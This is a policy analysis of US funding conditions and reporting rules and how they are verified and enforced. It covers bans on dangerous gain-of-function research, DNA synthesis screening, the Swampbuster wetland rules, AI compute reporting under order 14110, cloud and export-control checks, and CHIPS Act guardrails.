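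The second of these, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that merely has the potential to achieve such an outcome can receive funding only after an independent federal panel has reviewed it. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition applies to funding the research, much like the one NIH placed on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1976.

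Researchers must state in writing whether each proposal falls into either category, and a designated official at their institution must certify that the application is accurate. If funded work unexpectedly proves dangerous, the researcher must stop it and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. EcoHealth's condition was similar but depended on one measured threshold, whereas the new rule requires researchers to keep judging whether their work could be dangerous.

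The federal panel may audit up to 25% of the statements that a proposal raises no concern. Random audits are a sensible way to test these statements, but "up to 25%" could mean none. Even at the maximum, a false statement would have a three in four chance of not being audited. An auditor who reads a proposal may see that the researcher has misclassified it, but to discover work the proposal never mentioned, he would need to visit the laboratory, examine its records or hear from someone who works there.

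The broad definition has drawbacks. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the old policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment, while the new one could apply to any biological agent. It advises institutions to prepare defensible procedures for telling banned research from research that only needs review. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would hinder the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead.

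An auditor would miss some of that harm. A cautious university at risk of a five-year ban may discourage its researchers from proposing lawful vaccine work, and nobody counts the proposals they never write. Paperwork similarly kept India's anaesthetists from getting ultrasound machines.

The policy was still taking effect in late 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions and until 16 January 2027 to add the new terms to their awards. Nobody could yet know whether the terms would uncover violations. The suspension of dangerous research under the 2025 order was to continue until agencies had guidance and reviews in place.

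### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen orders

Biologists often order synthetic DNA from a company, or make it themselves with a benchtop machine. Many suppliers check whether an order matches part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to the mid-2000s, when private groups developed software that companies could use voluntarily.

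OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) turned this voluntary practice into a funding condition. The White House science office issued it under President Biden's executive order on AI. Federally funded biologists could buy DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed it. Order 14292 called for a revision within 90 days, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the health department's preparedness office, told readers to wait for the new version.

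The replacement came 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Grantees must now buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers, screen orders with software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers and screening services must report suspicious orders to the government. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violations carry the same penalties as under order 14292, including exposure under the False Claims Act.

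The purchasing rule is easier to check than a promise not to do dangerous research. Each purchase leaves an invoice, and an auditor can compare the seller's name with the list of certified suppliers without judging anyone's experiment. The screening companies are third-party reporters and see the order before the customer receives any DNA. NIST will also test suppliers and screening software to see what they miss, which could let the government estimate the detection rate. Florida has not tested its airports in a similar way.

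The rules phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reactions collected by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for all its new work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules apply only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories. She added that people can alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier, so even perfect screening would miss part of the problem.

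### Research without federal money

In 2022, researchers at Boston University published a study of an altered COVID-19 virus. NIH's infectious disease institute said the university should have consulted it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its federal grants had only helped develop the tools.

The July 2026 policy narrows this gap. Any institution that receives federal life-science funding must now assess all its life-science research and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder every year, whoever pays for them, including foreign backers. But the ban itself still applies only to federally funded research, and the policy "strongly" encourages institutions to stop dangerous research that others fund but does not require it. Order 14292 had called for a public source of information about dangerous research,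 but under the policy, agencies will treat the reports on non-federal work as proprietary business information where appropriate, so outsiders may not be able to check them.

A company or private institute that takes no federal money doesn't have to report anything under the policy. The government encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its eligibility for federal funding later, which is a weak threat to a company that has never wanted a grant. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require "additional statutory action". In November 2026 the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described new legislation as something the working group would explore.

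The U.S. Congress' *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (2025) would give the order the force of law, making it harder for a later president to revoke. The bill would do little to limit research done without federal funding, because the order's penalties are terms of federal awards. For everyone else, the order only asks officials to develop a strategy and propose legislation.

DNA screening has better prospects because a law could regulate suppliers regardless of who their customers are. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, are before Congress. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier, including those that sell only to private customers, and to pass it early in 2027. If the bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in January, they will have to be reintroduced.

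Companies that make synthetic DNA have their own reason to want a law, because under a funding condition those that screen every order must compete with companies that skip the cost and sell to private buyers. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of US synthetic DNA companies and the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for mandatory screening. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, describes an earlier letter to the White House from five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) also describes unusual agreement between the parties, but warns of gridlock in Congress and of companies gaining too much influence over the rules.

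Foreign laboratories are harder to cover. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep selling to Americans, which could spread the practice without a treaty. The July 2026 policy instead bans federal funding for any life-science research in "countries of concern" (order 14292 gives China as an example). Risky work in other countries can receive federal money only if the funding agency finds the foreign institution's oversight adequate. Laboratories that lose American funding can continue with other money, and they will no longer owe the United States any reports.

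## US farm payments that depend on leaving wetlands undrained

The contiguous United States has lost more than half of the wetlands it had in colonial times, mainly because people drained them for farming and development. Wetlands absorb floodwater, filter pollution and shelter wildlife. Some federal programmes pay farmers to protect wetlands, but other farm payments can encourage farmers to drain them and plant more crops.

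Congress tried to remove this contradiction in the Food Security Act of 1985. Under a provision nicknamed Swampbuster, a farmer who drains a wetland to grow crops can lose federal farm payments. Swampbuster sets no criminal penalty, and a farmer who takes no federal money can ignore it. Other laws protect some wetlands directly, but in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Water Act did not cover certain isolated ones. Swampbuster still applies to those, including many prairie potholes, the small ponds and marshes scattered across upper Midwest farmland.

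Draining a wetland is easier to detect than banned virology work, which can be done inside a laboratory, because drainage happens outdoors and its effects last for years. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) have also estimated what farmers would lose and gain by draining, so the leverage of farm payments is easier to measure than that of biology grants.

### From the farmer's certificate to the penalty

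To receive payments, a farmer signs a form certifying that he complies with Swampbuster and a companion rule on soil erosion. If he plans to clear new land, he can use the same form to request an official wetland determination. The Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS), a USDA agency, then examines the soil, water and plants and marks which areas are wetland. A landowner can ask for a review later, but NRCS will redo a determination only if it no longer reliably describes the site, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Federal Court Finds Swampbuster Constitutional*.

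Each year NRCS staff visit a random sample of tracts, or units of farmland. If they find a violation they cannot excuse, they report it to the Farm Service Agency, which controls the payments. The farmer can then ask for a waiver on the grounds that he acted in good faith. A committee of local farmers, elected by other farmers, usually decides. A waiver lets him keep his payments and gives him 12 months to correct the violation. He can also keep his payments by making up for the lost wetland, for example by creating one elsewhere.

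Without a waiver or an exemption, he can lose the payments for his whole farm, even if he drained only one corner of it.

### Few checks and many waivers

GAO's *Agricultural Conservation* (2003) found that NRCS was checking about 13,000 of 4.5 million tracts each year, down from 42,000 in 1997. These checks covered the erosion rule as well as Swampbuster. About a fifth of the sampled tracts were where a wetland violation was very unlikely, such as on dry rangeland. NRCS counted these tracts as compliant, which helped it report a compliance rate of 98%.

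Almost half of the local offices skipped at least one required step, and 36% did not check for wetland violations during their visits. One Colorado office had reported four years of full compliance on about 40 tracts, but could find no evidence that anyone had inspected them.

NRCS staff spend most of their time advising farmers, often in the small communities where they live, and many dislike also having to punish them. They made about 2.1 million advisory visits in 2000 and 2001 and issued waivers for problems they noticed on only 22 of those visits.

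The Farm Service Agency waived 61% of the violations that NRCS referred to it from 1993 to 2001, counting erosion and wetland cases together. Farmers lost $12.4 million of the $59.6 million they stood to lose. In one Nebraska county, the committee waived eight violations by a single farmer in 2001, although NRCS had already waived 16 others since 1999. Of the roughly 400 offices that answered GAO's question about wetland violators, 80% said that fewer than one in twenty had lost any payments since 1997.

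The size of the penalty may have made committees reluctant to impose it. In 1996 Congress abolished smaller, graduated penalties for most violations, so a committee had to take away either all of a neighbour's payments or none. The share of threatened payments that farmers lost fell from 40% in 1996 to 4.5% in 2001. The same law made good-faith waivers easier to get, so the lack of smaller penalties may explain only part of the fall.

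A later audit, GAO's *Farm Programs* (2021), covered only wetlands and found similar problems. From 2010 to 2018, committees granted 243 of 301 requests (81%) for good-faith waivers, sometimes on weak grounds and to farmers with earlier violations. NRCS aimed to check about 1% of tracts nationally each year. In North and South Dakota, the states with the most wetland, it found fewer than five violators a year on about 417,000 tracts.

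If the sample covered the Dakotas evenly, staff checked about 4,170 tracts there each year. Five violators among those would suggest about 500 across both states. This estimate assumes that staff recognised every violation on the tracts they visited, which the 2003 audit gives good reason to doubt.

USDA has since tightened its guidance on waivers, and in March 2024 NRCS began to consider the risk of a violation when choosing tracts. But USDA has resisted telling its staff to report every potential violation they see. It told GAO in May 2024 that it might lack the authority and that doing so would damage its relationships with farmers. GAO disagreed about the authority, and its recommendation was still open in January 2025.

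### How much wetland the rule protects

Farmers converted an average of 235,000 acres of wetland a year from 1974 to 1983, and 27,000 a year from 1992 to 1997. Swampbuster does not explain the whole decline. About half of the country's original wetlands were already gone by 1985, many of the remaining ones were not worth draining, and other laws protected some of them. USDA's Economic Research Service estimated that Swampbuster and the erosion rule together were protecting between 1.5 and 3.3 million acres of vulnerable wetland. The range is wide because it is hard to know what farmers would have done without the rules.

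The evidence for the erosion rule is better because researchers could compare similar fields. *Conservation Compliance* (Claassen, Bowman and colleagues, 2017) found that water erosion between 1982 and 1997 fell by 39% on highly erodible fields under the rule and by 24% on those outside it. Farmers stood to lose the same payments under both rules, so this finding is some reason to think that Swampbuster also changed what they did.

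A national land survey, which provides a check on the enforcement figures, found that farmers drained only 0.63% of wetlands for agriculture between 1982 and 2012. The survey revisits the same points of land over time, so its results do not depend on whether local officials are willing to report their neighbours. The results suggest that draining has been uncommon, even though the chance of a penalty was small. The survey cannot show how much of the low drainage rate is due to Swampbuster.

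The rule also has good coverage. About 93% of cultivated cropland in 2012 was on farms that received income support or subsidised crop insurance. Only 36% of farms received the main kinds of payment in 2010, but large farms were much more likely to receive them. GAO's *Farm Programs* (1990) criticised the rule for leaving out wetlands on farms that took no federal money. Claassen and colleagues estimate that about 10% of wetlands in the five prairie pothole states are on farms with no payments to lose.

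### Crop prices and crop insurance

The government makes most of its income-support payments when crop prices or farm revenues are low. When prices rise, those payments shrink and drained fields become more profitable, so a farmer who drains a wetland gives up less in payments and earns more from the land.

Until 2014, farmers also received "direct payments" regardless of crop prices, so the government kept some leverage when prices were high. Claassen (2012) warned in *The Future of Environmental Compliance Incentives in U.S. Agriculture* that ending these payments would weaken the incentive on many farms, and suggested that crop insurance could help replace it. The government pays part of farmers' insurance premiums, and this subsidy rises with crop prices because a more valuable crop costs more to insure.

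In 1996 Congress removed crop insurance from the Swampbuster penalty. In 2014 it ended direct payments and made crop insurance premium subsidies subject to the penalty instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Conservation Compliance and U.S. Farm Policy* (2015) explains that a farmer who converts five or more acres of wetland after 7 February 2014 can lose the subsidy, but may get one or two additional insurance years to repair the damage.

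Claassen and colleagues used 2010 crop prices to estimate how strong an incentive the payments gave farmers in the pothole states not to drain wetlands. About 75% of the wetland that farmers could profitably convert, or 2.6 million acres, was on farms where the payments at risk clearly exceeded the income from draining. Without the link to crop insurance, the figure would be 2.2 million acres, according to USDA's Economic Research Service. The study found a similar but larger effect for the erosion rule, and the insurance link mattered most when crop prices were high.

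These estimates compare the payments a farmer would lose by draining a wetland with the gain from draining it, using local land rents as an upper limit on the gain. They leave out the chance of being caught, so they overstate how strongly the payments deter draining.

### An illustration for one farm

In 2001, USDA threatened to withhold about $6.4 million from 170 farmers, an average of about $37,600 each. By comparison, a hypothetical Iowa farmer would gain $5,400 a year by draining nine acres of wetland, if the cleared land were worth $20,000 an acre, or $180,000 in all, and farmland earned 3% of its value a year.

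His leverage is $37,600 divided by $5,400, or about 7. If being caught would cost him one year's payments, he has a financial reason to comply only if the chance of that happening is above 14% a year. The necessary chance is lower if he would lose more:

| Loss if USDA penalises him | Amount | Chance of a penalty needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| One year's payments | $37,600 | 14% |
| Ten years' payments | $376,000 | 1.4% |
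| Ten years' payments at double the 2001 average | $752,000 | 0.7% |

Suppose NRCS checks 1% of tracts a year and always recognises a violation, and the committee refuses a waiver 19% of the time. The chance of a penalty is then about 0.2% a year, too low for any row of the table.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the payment figure dates from 2001 and includes farmers who broke the erosion rule, and the land value and 3% return are assumptions. Even if those assumptions are right, $5,400 is too high because it does not account for the cost of clearing the land or the wetland's earlier value. The calculation also leaves out some deterrents. Someone might report the farmer, a committee is supposed to refuse a waiver to anyone who drained a wetland deliberately, and even with a waiver the farmer would have to undo the work or replace the wetland.

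The weak point of these payment conditions is the low chance of a penalty. Doubling the payments would halve the percentages in the table, while checking every tract would make a penalty 100 times as likely.

### Checking from the air

An agency could realistically check far more tracts because a drained wetland is visible from the air. It can compare photographs from different years and look for crops where there used to be a pond. If this caught 80% of new drainage within a year and committees kept granting waivers at the same rate, the chance of a penalty would be about 15%, which is enough even for the first row.

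The photograph shows the result of the banned act, which is close to observing the act directly. Enforcing Swampbuster therefore takes much less guesswork than working from an ultrasound register or a list of dual-use equipment in Iraq. The evidence also lasts, so an inspector who misses a drained pothole this year can still find it later, whereas officials in India cannot go back and hear what a doctor told a patient.

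The photographs would still produce false alarms, partly because ponds shrink in dry years. A false-alarm rate of 1% in the Dakotas would flag about 4,170 lawful tracts a year, roughly as many as a 1% random sample would cover. But staff could visit the flagged tracts before anyone lost money, and they would find more violations than by visiting tracts at random. GAO suggested using farmers' reports of how many acres they plant in a similar way, since these could reveal fields that have grown.

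Some wetlands are harder to recognise because many potholes hold water for only part of the year and may be dry in summer, when USDA generally maps wetlands. South Dakota News Watch's *Lack of enforcement allows some South Dakota farmers to illegally convert wetlands* describes how farmers can also drain land through buried pipes. The pipes are hidden, but a crop growing on a former marsh is visible.

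Any comparison also needs a reliable record of where the wetlands were. NRCS had treated most determinations made before 1996 as inaccurate because the maps behind them left out many wetlands. Its North Dakota office later changed that policy improperly, according to an Inspector General's report summarised in the Izaak Walton League of America's *Policy Pulse*. The change cut the area eligible for protection in the state by an estimated 75%, and some farmers drained wetlands with official permission while keeping their subsidised insurance. Even perfect photographs of that land would not have shown a violation, because officials had permitted the drainage.

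Another federal programme in the same region shows that enforcement can work. The Fish and Wildlife Service buys easements, permanent legal promises by landowners not to drain their wetlands. GAO's *Wetlands Preservation* examined four of the service's districts and found reasonable assurance that the service would detect violators, partly because it kept accurate, up-to-date records. Unlike NRCS, the service had bought a property right in the land it was checking.

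### Constitutional limits on funding conditions

Congress can use funding conditions to pursue goals that it could not impose directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of certain highway grants from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court said that the spending must serve the general welfare, and that the condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the programme and not conflict with another part of the Constitution. It also said that the pressure on a state must not amount to compulsion.

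A funding condition on states can be unconstitutional if it puts too much pressure on them to accept. The Supreme Court found that Congress had done this in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). States that refused to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which could be more than 10% of a state's budget.

An Iowa landowner, James Conlan, tried to extend this protection to farmers. His company, CTM Holdings, bought about 72 acres in 2022, including nine that NRCS had classified as wetland in 2010. The company sued USDA in April 2024, arguing that Congress was using payments to regulate land it had no power to regulate directly, and that Swampbuster in effect took an easement over the wetland without compensation.

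On 29 May 2025, Chief Judge C.J. Williams of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa ruled for USDA in *CTM Holdings, LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture*. He held that the company could not bring its claims because it had never asked for a review of the 2010 determination and had not lost any payments. He also rejected its constitutional arguments. He wrote that *Dole* allows Congress to attach conditions in areas it cannot regulate directly, and that the limit on coercion protects the sovereignty of states, which a landowner does not have. He added that even if the limit applied, the company had not shown how much losing the payments would hurt it.

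The judge also reasoned that the company accepted the payments voluntarily and could use its land however it liked if it was willing to lose them. That choice is harder for a landowner with a tenant. USDA had warned Conlan that a violation would endanger his tenants' payments too, possibly including those for their other farms. The tenant on this land ran 18 other farms, covering more than 2,000 acres. Conlan could give up his own payments, but he might struggle to find a tenant willing to risk payments on other farms for nine acres.

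Food & Water Watch, one of the groups that had joined the case on USDA's side, reports in *Victory* (2025) that the company let the deadline for an appeal pass on 28 July 2025. The ruling does not bind other courts, but according to farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, courts have consistently upheld Swampbuster as a use of Congress's spending power.

The court in *Williams* did not decide whether USDA's tight limits on reviews of old wetland determinations are lawful. The regulation that sets those limits was also at issue in *Foster v. USDA*, a South Dakota case. In 2024, the Supreme Court set aside an appeals court's ruling for USDA in that case. If landowners convince the courts that the limits are unlawful, NRCS may have to re-examine many old determinations with the same staff who now check 1% of tracts.

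## US rules on computing clusters and conditions on chip and data-centre money

An aerial photograph can reveal a new data centre as easily as a drained wetland, but not what the data centre's chips are doing. For about a year, the US government tried to find this out by requiring companies to report their largest training runs and, separately, any cluster of chips big enough to carry one out.

### What order 14110 required

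President Biden's executive order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on models and equipment (Federal Register, 2023). A company had to report any planned or ongoing training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP.

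In the equipment report, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to disclose its location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ floating-point operations per second for AI training. The fast links matter because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results.

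The order only required reports, so a company could train a model of any size on any cluster as long as it told the Commerce Department.

### From a cluster to a training run

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for training, so a cluster needs about 100,000 of them to reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that peak speed, the time to reach the training threshold is

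10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training runs are slower because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. If the cluster runs at 40% of peak speed, the run takes about 29 days, so the owner of a reportable cluster could cross the training threshold in a month.

Smaller clusters could also cross the reporting threshold for training runs. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the reportable size, would take about 290 days at 40% use. The developer would still have to report the training to Commerce, but Commerce would have no equipment report to compare it with. The comparison is also inconclusive when a company reports a huge cluster but no training run, because it may be using its chips to serve customers.

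The number of chips needed to trigger a report also depends on how their speed is measured. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips might be enough. Its advertised speed doubles again with "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero, and using that speed would lower the number to 25,000.

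### The survey and the proposed quarterly rule

Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industries that matter to national defence. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models. In October, it announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that companies had reported their safety-test results, training plans and large clusters. The announcement gave no names or numbers, so outsiders could not judge whether the reports were complete.

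In September 2024 Commerce proposed to make the reports quarterly. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email a notice listing any reportable training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that reported once and then had nothing more to declare would have to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

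The draft changed the definition of a cluster by raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second, leaving out sparsity and no longer requiring all the machines to be in a single data centre. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise a developer could have halved its reported compute by counting them as one.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, far fewer than the number of ultrasound clinics in India or the 4.5 million tracts under the US farm rules. An agency could visit even 15 companies every year, and the Defense Production Act allows inspections of records and premises. But the draft rule relied on written questions and set no schedule for visits.

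Wilfully refusing to provide information under the Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A $10,000 fine would not deter a company spending that much, although the risk of prison might deter its executives.

### What companies and campaigners wanted changed

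Trade groups mostly accepted the idea of reporting but objected to the schedule. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. Commerce had estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which CCIA called a vast underestimate. Even ten times as many hours would amount to fewer than two full-time employees per company, which is not much for a business that can afford such a training run.

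The complaints about security were stronger. SIIA, a software industry group, warned in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that email was unsafe for sending sensitive information about AI models. Anyone who broke into the government's inbox might learn where the largest clusters were and how their owners protected them. SIIA also feared that Commerce would collect more data than it could use, as the UN inspectors did in Iraq. It wanted companies to measure training compute consistently.

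Less frequent reports would have made it easier for a training run to finish before the Commerce Department heard of it. A 29-day run can start and finish between two quarterly reports, and the draft rule addressed this by asking for plans six months ahead. But if a company decided on a run at short notice, the department might not hear of it for three months, or for a year under the annual schedule that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) preferred. *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with dangerous AI, suggested extra reports for important unexpected developments and a schedule based on the typical length of training runs.

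Other commenters wanted ways to check what companies reported. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, proposed a confidential reporting channel for employees of AI companies and a register of large collections of chips. The channel would have resembled the lawsuits that insiders can bring over false grant certificates, except that employees would not have received a share of any money recovered.

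The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. Congress did not, and President Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), he issued a further order three days later directing his advisers to look for actions taken under order 14110 that conflicted with the new policy. The reporting duty ended less than a year after the first survey, before Commerce had finished the quarterly reporting rule.

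### Laws that rely on developers' own figures

Other laws still use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce serious risks | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety information; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
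| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws caps training compute. A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can contest this. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer knows best how much compute it used, so it is the natural source for the figure, but it also has a reason to report 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the real figure is slightly above 10²⁶. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the cost of the run in the earlier example. The European Commission can demand documents, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, so a false figure could be discovered. But none of the three laws requires a separate report on clusters like the one in order 14110, which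 would have let a regulator compare the developer's figure with the capacity of its equipment.

### What a cloud provider could report

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. To bill a customer, the provider has to know how many chips they used and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this information to check what developers tell regulators. Providers would keep records, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules.

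A cloud provider can work out an upper limit on a customer's training compute from the bill alone. Even at peak 16-bit speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 28 million H100-hours, so a customer who rented only 20 million cannot have done one at that precision. At 40% of that speed, the run needs 69 million. If a customer rented between 28 million and 69 million H100-hours, the provider would have to check how heavily the chips were used.

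Providers can already see basic data of that kind, which Heim and colleagues think would probably let them distinguish large-scale training from everyday use of a finished model. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers could not tell what material a model had learned from or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. Customers might also try to disguise their training, and the proposed methods would have to withstand that. If a developer spread its training over several providers, each would see only part of the total, so an agency would need to combine their reports.

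Cloud reporting works less well for the largest developers, because some of them own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with companies that own them. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's internal use of its own chips, so that it cannot avoid them by claiming to have no customer. This would improve coverage, but a report by Google's cloud business on Google's own models would be a self-declaration, without the independence of a third-party report.

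Order 14110 told Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The providers' foreign resellers would have to verify customers' identities. Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) dates the draft rules to 29 January 2024. Commerce had not finished them when Biden left office and seems not to have done so since.

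### Customer checks and chip location in late 2026

In November 2026 Commerce addressed the same problem through export controls, aiming to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting chips abroad that they could not lawfully import. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a restricted company with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% use, that many chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just below the European threshold.

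Suppliers have to ask data centres about their customers, including the customers' ultimate owners. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, so suppliers lose the usual advantage of not asking. Commerce also adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so a restricted company cannot avoid the limit by spreading its chips over several connected buildings. The rule does not show how much computing power anyone uses for training, and it does not restrict what American developers train.

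The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If the US and Malaysia both collect good records, they could compare them much as the UN compared Iraq's purchases with its suppliers' sales.

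Commerce used the same rule to repeal the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it said nobody had enforced. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the Diffusion Rule's cap on the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. The cap limited equipment much more directly than order 14110 had, but only abroad.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell Commerce if they learned that a chip had been diverted. One method is to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. This would help find smuggled chips but would not show what they were being used for. The bill does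 not appear to have become law by the start of December 2026, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a bipartisan push for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill.

### CHIPS Act money and factories in China

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for making chips in the United States. Congress attached conditions, often called guardrails, to keep recipients from using the savings to build up China's chip industry. A recipient may not materially expand its chip manufacturing capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years after an award.

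Commerce's 2023 rule defined a material expansion as an increase of more than 5% in a factory's capacity. For older types of chip, it allowed existing factories to grow by up to 10%. A recipient may also build a new factory for older chips if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in the country where the factory is.

A recipient must notify Commerce before a significant expansion in one of these countries, even if it believes an exception applies. Commerce then has 90 days to decide whether the plan breaks the agreement. If the plan does, the recipient has 45 days to prove that it has stopped, or it may have to repay the entire award. Commerce can instead negotiate measures to reduce the risk to national security, so it is not limited to doing nothing or demanding all the money back. The committees that enforce the US wetland rules have had trouble choosing between those two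 options.

This condition is unusually easy to check. A chip factory takes years to build, and a large expansion usually involves new buildings and specialised machines from a few suppliers. A company that had received $6.6 billion, roughly what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was awarded, and expected a 90% chance of being caught would have a financial reason to comply unless the expansion were worth more than $5.9 billion. The smaller limits are harder to police, since a factory might raise its output by 6% with better machines in the same building.

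The Act also restricts joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organisations. A recipient that violates this restriction could again lose its full award, but a research agreement is much easier to hide than a factory.

The US government has since changed the terms for Intel, its largest recipient. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the company in return for money it had mostly promised as grants. Intel said the government would drop the repayment and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. The revised deal reportedly kept the limits on expansion in certain countries, but it is less clear how much Intel would have to repay for breaking them. Congress had also raised a separate tax credit for US chip factories from 25% to 35% of the investment. Companies can lose that credit for similar expansions abroad, so the increase gave the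 government more leverage over those that claim it.

The conditions all concern where companies make chips and with whom they share technology. A recipient can sell its American-made chips to a developer planning the largest training run in history without violating any of these conditions.

### Conditions on data-centre subsidies

No enacted US funding condition limits how much compute anyone may use to train an AI model. Some federal support favours larger facilities. For example, a July 2025 White House order to speed up data-centre permits covers only projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI.

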